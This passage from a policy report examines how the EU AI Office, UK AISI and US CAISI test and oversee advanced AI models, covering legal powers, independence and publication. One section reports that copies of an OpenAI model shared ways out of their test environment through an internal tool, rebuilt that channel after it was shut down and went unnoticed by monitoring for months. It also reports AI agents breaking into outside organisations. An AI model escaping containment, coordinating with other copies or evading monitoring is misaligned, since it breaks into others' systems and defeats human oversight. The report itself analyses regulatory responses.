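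These rules create a problem for private tests, because the company's experts have to examine the exercises to check whether the test was fair. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances, when the harm from disclosure would outweigh the document's importance to the company's defence. The experts' duty of secrecy reduces but does not remove the risk that the exercises will end up in training data. The Office should keep a second set of similar exercises that it never cites in a case.

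The company has no right of access to the Commission's internal documents, so evaluators should keep the test record separate from their private discussions about what the Commission ought to do. If an engineer writes both in the same file, officials will have to separate them, and a court may suspect that the officials removed something relevant.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. An information request, a request for access or an invitation to structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and court proceedings suspend the period. A breach that ended in August 2026 could therefore lead to a fine in August 2036, or later after litigation. By then the company will have withdrawn the model, and the regulation contains no express duty to keep it available. The Office could ask for a preserved copy as a condition of access, and it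 should save the test's whole software environment along with the scores.

The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which may include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if the company had no good answer to it. A single confirmed break-in, with a full record of how the model did it, might support such an order, whereas a precise estimate of the success rate could take weeks. The Office can gather this evidence in an emergency only if it already has containers, exercises and trained staff.

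### The first requests and the two inquiries

The AI Office's first information requests, dated 24 August 2026, went to only some providers. Henna Virkkunen later explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of the others, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission has not named the recipients.

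OpenAI and Anthropic were probably among the companies already in dialogue. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the Commission was talking to both about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

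The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

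By 6 December 2026, 104 days after the first requests, there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered access to any model under Article 92. OpenAI and Anthropic had released at least five new models in that time, counting Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as one. A slow start is understandable, since the Office has to read the replies before it can judge them insufficient. But at this pace, most evaluations would come too late for the model concerned.

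A compulsory evaluation might not help much in these two inquiries anyway. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, an analyst at the think tank CEP, summarises what two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August. Several copies of a model had used an internal software tool as a message board to share ways out of the test environment. OpenAI found the board and shut it down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring system missed the behaviour, which was discovered about two months later because of an unrelated outage.

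Technical tests could not show what OpenAI knew, as in Google's Street View case. To find out why OpenAI let a model keep running after the company discovered the message board, the Office needs server logs, internal messages and interviews. It also needs engineers who can tell from the logs whether OpenAI should have noticed the escape sooner.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because both happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

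Küsters thinks the exemption probably covers the Hugging Face incident, because the OpenAI model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market, which would leave no clear channel for reporting an escape before release. He considers this a structural gap because the most demanding tests take place before a model goes on sale, and he notes that aviation investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

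Others read the exemption more narrowly. Pistillo (2025), in the Apollo Research memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, starts from the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it for real work, even if no customer ever uses it. The exemption would then cover only the research and testing that come before internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release. She notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role in the incident.

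This argument has several weak points when applied to the July incidents. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment arguably remains exempt, so the Commission might have to show that OpenAI's staff were already using the model for other work when it escaped. That use would also need some connection with the EU. The words about putting something into service concern AI systems, but the AI Office's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market. A passage in the Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as they don't affect people's rights. A company that uses a model to build its next product might struggle to rely on that passage.

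The Commission could instead rely on the companies' duties for models they already sell. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, which under the code of practice includes development before release. If an escaped model was an early version of one that later went on sale, poor containment during its testing could count as a breach of that duty. Stanciuc reports that sources told Bloomberg the incidents might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In October, however, legal experts had questioned whether the Act covered such research. The argument would be much weaker for a model that OpenAI never released.

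On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the stronger case about tests of purely experimental models, while the Commission seems to have the stronger case about models that were already in use or later went on sale. A court may eventually have to decide, so the Office needs evidence that a capability test alone would not provide, such as when employees first used each model and for what.

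The answer will also determine how early the Office can insist on seeing a model. If the exemption ends only at release, the Office will have to ask for earlier access, as AISI does. If it ends when employees start using a model, the Commission may be able to demand access months before the model reaches customers. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the AI companies. They could watch tests as they happened, and would probably have heard about the message board long before the conference. They could also spare the Office from reconstructing events from documents the company selected. But an access decision under Article 92 has to state the purpose of the evaluation and set a deadline, so a permanent presence would probably need new legislation or the company's consent. American companies might refuse,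 particularly if their own government wants to see new models first. The teams would also be hard for a small office to staff, since four people at each of five companies would take up half of the safety unit's roughly 40 staff.

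## Independence, publication and political control

A testing body with skilled staff and access to models can still be of little use if politicians control what it studies and who it can share its findings with. The US Commerce Department's testing centre is the clearest example. It has kept testing models under two presidents, but since 2025 it has been renamed twice, lost two directors and needed White House approval to publish some of its work.

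### The 2025 mandate

In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre became industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

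The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed. Before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an official could have called such an escape speculative and told staff to work on something else.

The technical work largely continued after the change of government. In July 2026, Transformer cited two sources familiar with the centre who said it was still testing leading models and doing research, as it had under President Biden. This is unsurprising, since testing hacking ability takes the same exercises and skills whichever party is in power.

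### Two directors in four months

Accounts differ on why Collin Burns lasted only four days as director in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall instead. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. On either account, the administration could drop a well-qualified director without giving a public reason.

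Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April announcement had simply called him the next director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre had no permanent director on 8 November, according to ABC News. Arvind Raman was acting director while running NIST, a job he had started on 30 June. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to negotiate with companies, argue for money or defend staff against political pressure.

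### The pause in published evaluations

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI was expected to continue its internal evaluations and its work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

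The administration had also removed information in May. Six days after the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, Rozen reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website.

Some publication continued despite the pause, so ABC News's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and NIST later posted an item about another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemical risks that the company Scale released in October. In November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven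 Uplift* (2026).

These publications cover Chinese models and testing methods. In late 2024, by contrast, the centre and its British counterpart published pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Kimi K3 assessment includes American models for comparison, but it doesn't replace a full report on a new American model.

Some findings about Chinese models may be missing too. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in these models (Khanna, 2026). Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking.

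The government has also kept its testing rules secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary framework it completed in August. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that the process could still influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. Without the framework, outsiders can't judge whether its tests are demanding enough.

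### Requests to resume publication

Democrats and a member of the president's own party asked for publication to resume. On 26 June, Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. He accepted that the NSA should assess threats to national security, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

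Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios seems to have replied publicly. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain the publication halt and the directors' departures, and Lutnick does not seem to have answered publicly either. Before both letters, a White House spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which is the nearest thing to an official explanation so far. In November, the White House also did not answer ABC News' specific questions about the centre.

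### The move towards the White House

In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the centre jointly six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. The White House therefore probably had influence over the centre before the October plan. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

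ABC News then reported, citing two former government officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders would find this informal arrangement hard to examine. If a report is late, Congress can't easily tell whether Raman, Lutnick or someone at the White House delayed it.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the publication pause lends some support to the fear that the White House will mute them, especially as Cairncross helped to order the pause. Officials can influence what the public learns without changing a result, by delaying a report, choosing a less demanding test or leaving a model off the list. Political control could also harm a company, for example if officials published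 only the bad results of a developer they disliked.

Supporters expect the move to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It had little influence when it was more distant from the White House. In June 2026, the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took the models offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technology's capabilities. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the decision to restrict exports, a decision that came out of a struggle among senior officials and advisers.

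The White House may also need the expertise. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that Cairncross's head of policy and Sriram Krishnan, one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy, both planned to leave. Three experienced CAISI officials could help fill the gap, but the centre would then have to replace them. Extra money is less certain because, although Kratsios supports it, Congress decides how much the centre gets.

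The argument about security secrets is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as an unpatched software flaw that a model found during a test. The NSA also has intelligence about real attackers, which could improve the tests but can't appear in a public report. The argument is weaker for overall scores. Six weeks after news of the pause, CAISI published how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack, so officials evidently thought this was safe. They may have had a special reason to warn people about Kimi K3, because anyone would soon be able to download its weights. But a similar summary for a closed American model would reveal little about how to carry out an attack.

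### What publication adds to technical capacity

Publishing an evaluation lets outsiders check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and that two of the best closed models succeeded six and seven times. From Kimi K3's result, a reader can calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate. The result therefore shows that the model can complete the attack, but not how reliably.

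The institutes also warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for triggering a security alert. The result therefore does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended company.

Published methods let other testers put their results on the same scale. In the Kimi K3 assessment, a 400-point advantage in hacking ability means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task 20% of the time, a model 400 points higher has a 71% chance of solving it. The assessment refers readers to earlier reports for the full method, so outsiders depend on the centre continuing to publish.

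Publication probably helps with recruitment too. A researcher who takes a large pay cut to spend two years in government will want work to show the next employer, such as a published evaluation or method. Secret reports can't be shown to employers, except perhaps in other parts of government. There seems to be no public evidence on whether the pause has affected CAISSI's applications or departures, but the pause adds another disadvantage to a job that already pays far less than industry.

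Other regulators can reuse published work. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its model completed 10% of a set of hacking exercises, but CAISSI publishes a result of 40% on the same set. The Office could ask the company about its token cap, prompts and treatment of refusals without first running its own test. If CAISSI keeps its result secret, the Office may never notice the discrepancy. Shared guides, such as the International Network's guide to automated tests, also save work. The American centre founded that network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

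Regular publication also makes interference easier to notice. If a centre normally reported on every major model within a month of its release, people would ask why a report was missing. If it publishes only when officials approve, outsiders can't tell whether it found no danger, didn't run the test or had its findings suppressed. A centre can publish its methods, settings and overall results while keeping the exercises private.

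### The independence of data protection authorities

EU law gives data protection authorities (DPAs) much stronger protection from politicians than any of the three AI bodies has. The GDPR requires each DPA to act with "complete independence" and forbids its members to take instructions from anyone. Members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Each DPA controls its own staff, has a separate public budget and must publish an annual report on its activities.

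The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted independence strictly, in cases decided under the data protection law that preceded the GDPR. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), it ruled against letting state governments supervise the regional authorities that monitored private companies. The court held that the risk of political influence alone compromised independence, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its supervisors. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), it objected that the authority's office was part of the Federal Chancellery and that the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work.

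Legal protection can still fail in practice. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary in April 2014, more than two years after he lost the post. A government can also weaken a legally independent authority by underfunding it, as the shortage of technologists at many data protection authorities shows.

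### The AI Office and AISI

The AI Office would fail the "complete independence" test that the court applied to Austria's authority, because the Office is part of a Commission department and its officials answer to a commissioner. That test comes from data protection law and doesn't apply to the Office. The Office's main protection is that the EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. The French government, for example, can't order the Office to drop a case against the French developer Mistral.

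The Commission can still let its other priorities influence a case. In September 2025, news agencies reported that it had delayed fining Google over its advertising business because the trade commissioner worried about relations with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so the objection delayed the penalty but did not prevent it. An AI Office case against an American company could meet the same objection, and the engineers who ran the test would have no vote on the outcome.

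The Scientific Panel provides a partial check. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, its members can formally alert the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk. The alert puts on record that officials received an independent warning, but the Commission decides whether to use its powers in response.

AISI has even less legal protection, since it is part of a ministry and no statute establishes it. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They could do this without a vote in Parliament. Civil service rules protect staff from dismissal on political grounds, but they don't give AISI control over its research programme or budget.

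Closeness to government has nevertheless helped AISI. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while she was AISI's Chief Technology Officer, and Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than CAISI has. AISI has also kept publishing, including an incident report on its own agents' attacks on real people and organisations. So being close to political leaders doesn't automatically silence a testing body. But AISI's openness depends on ministers continuing to allow it, and a future government could stop it as quickly as the Trump administration paused CAISI's reports.

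| | What protects it | What remains open to political control |
|---|---|---|
| DPAs | Ban on instructions, fixed terms, limited grounds for dismissal, separate budget | The size of the budget and the choice of new leaders |
| AI Office | Powers set by law; commissioners' independence from national governments | Priorities, staffing, timing and the final decision, all within the Commission |
| AISI | Civil service employment rules; support from ministers | Mandate, budget, leadership and publication |
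| CAISSI | Support in Congress; federal employment rules | Mandate, leadership, publication and reporting lines |

Congress could give CAISI more protection by establishing it in law. The bill the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June would do this, and calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, perhaps as a separate agency within the Commerce Department. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the CFPB's experience shows that leaders can stop much of an agency's work while the law that created it remains in force. To protect the centre's findings as well, the law would need to limit the grounds for removing the director and require the centre to publish its evaluations, with a narrow exception for security secrets.
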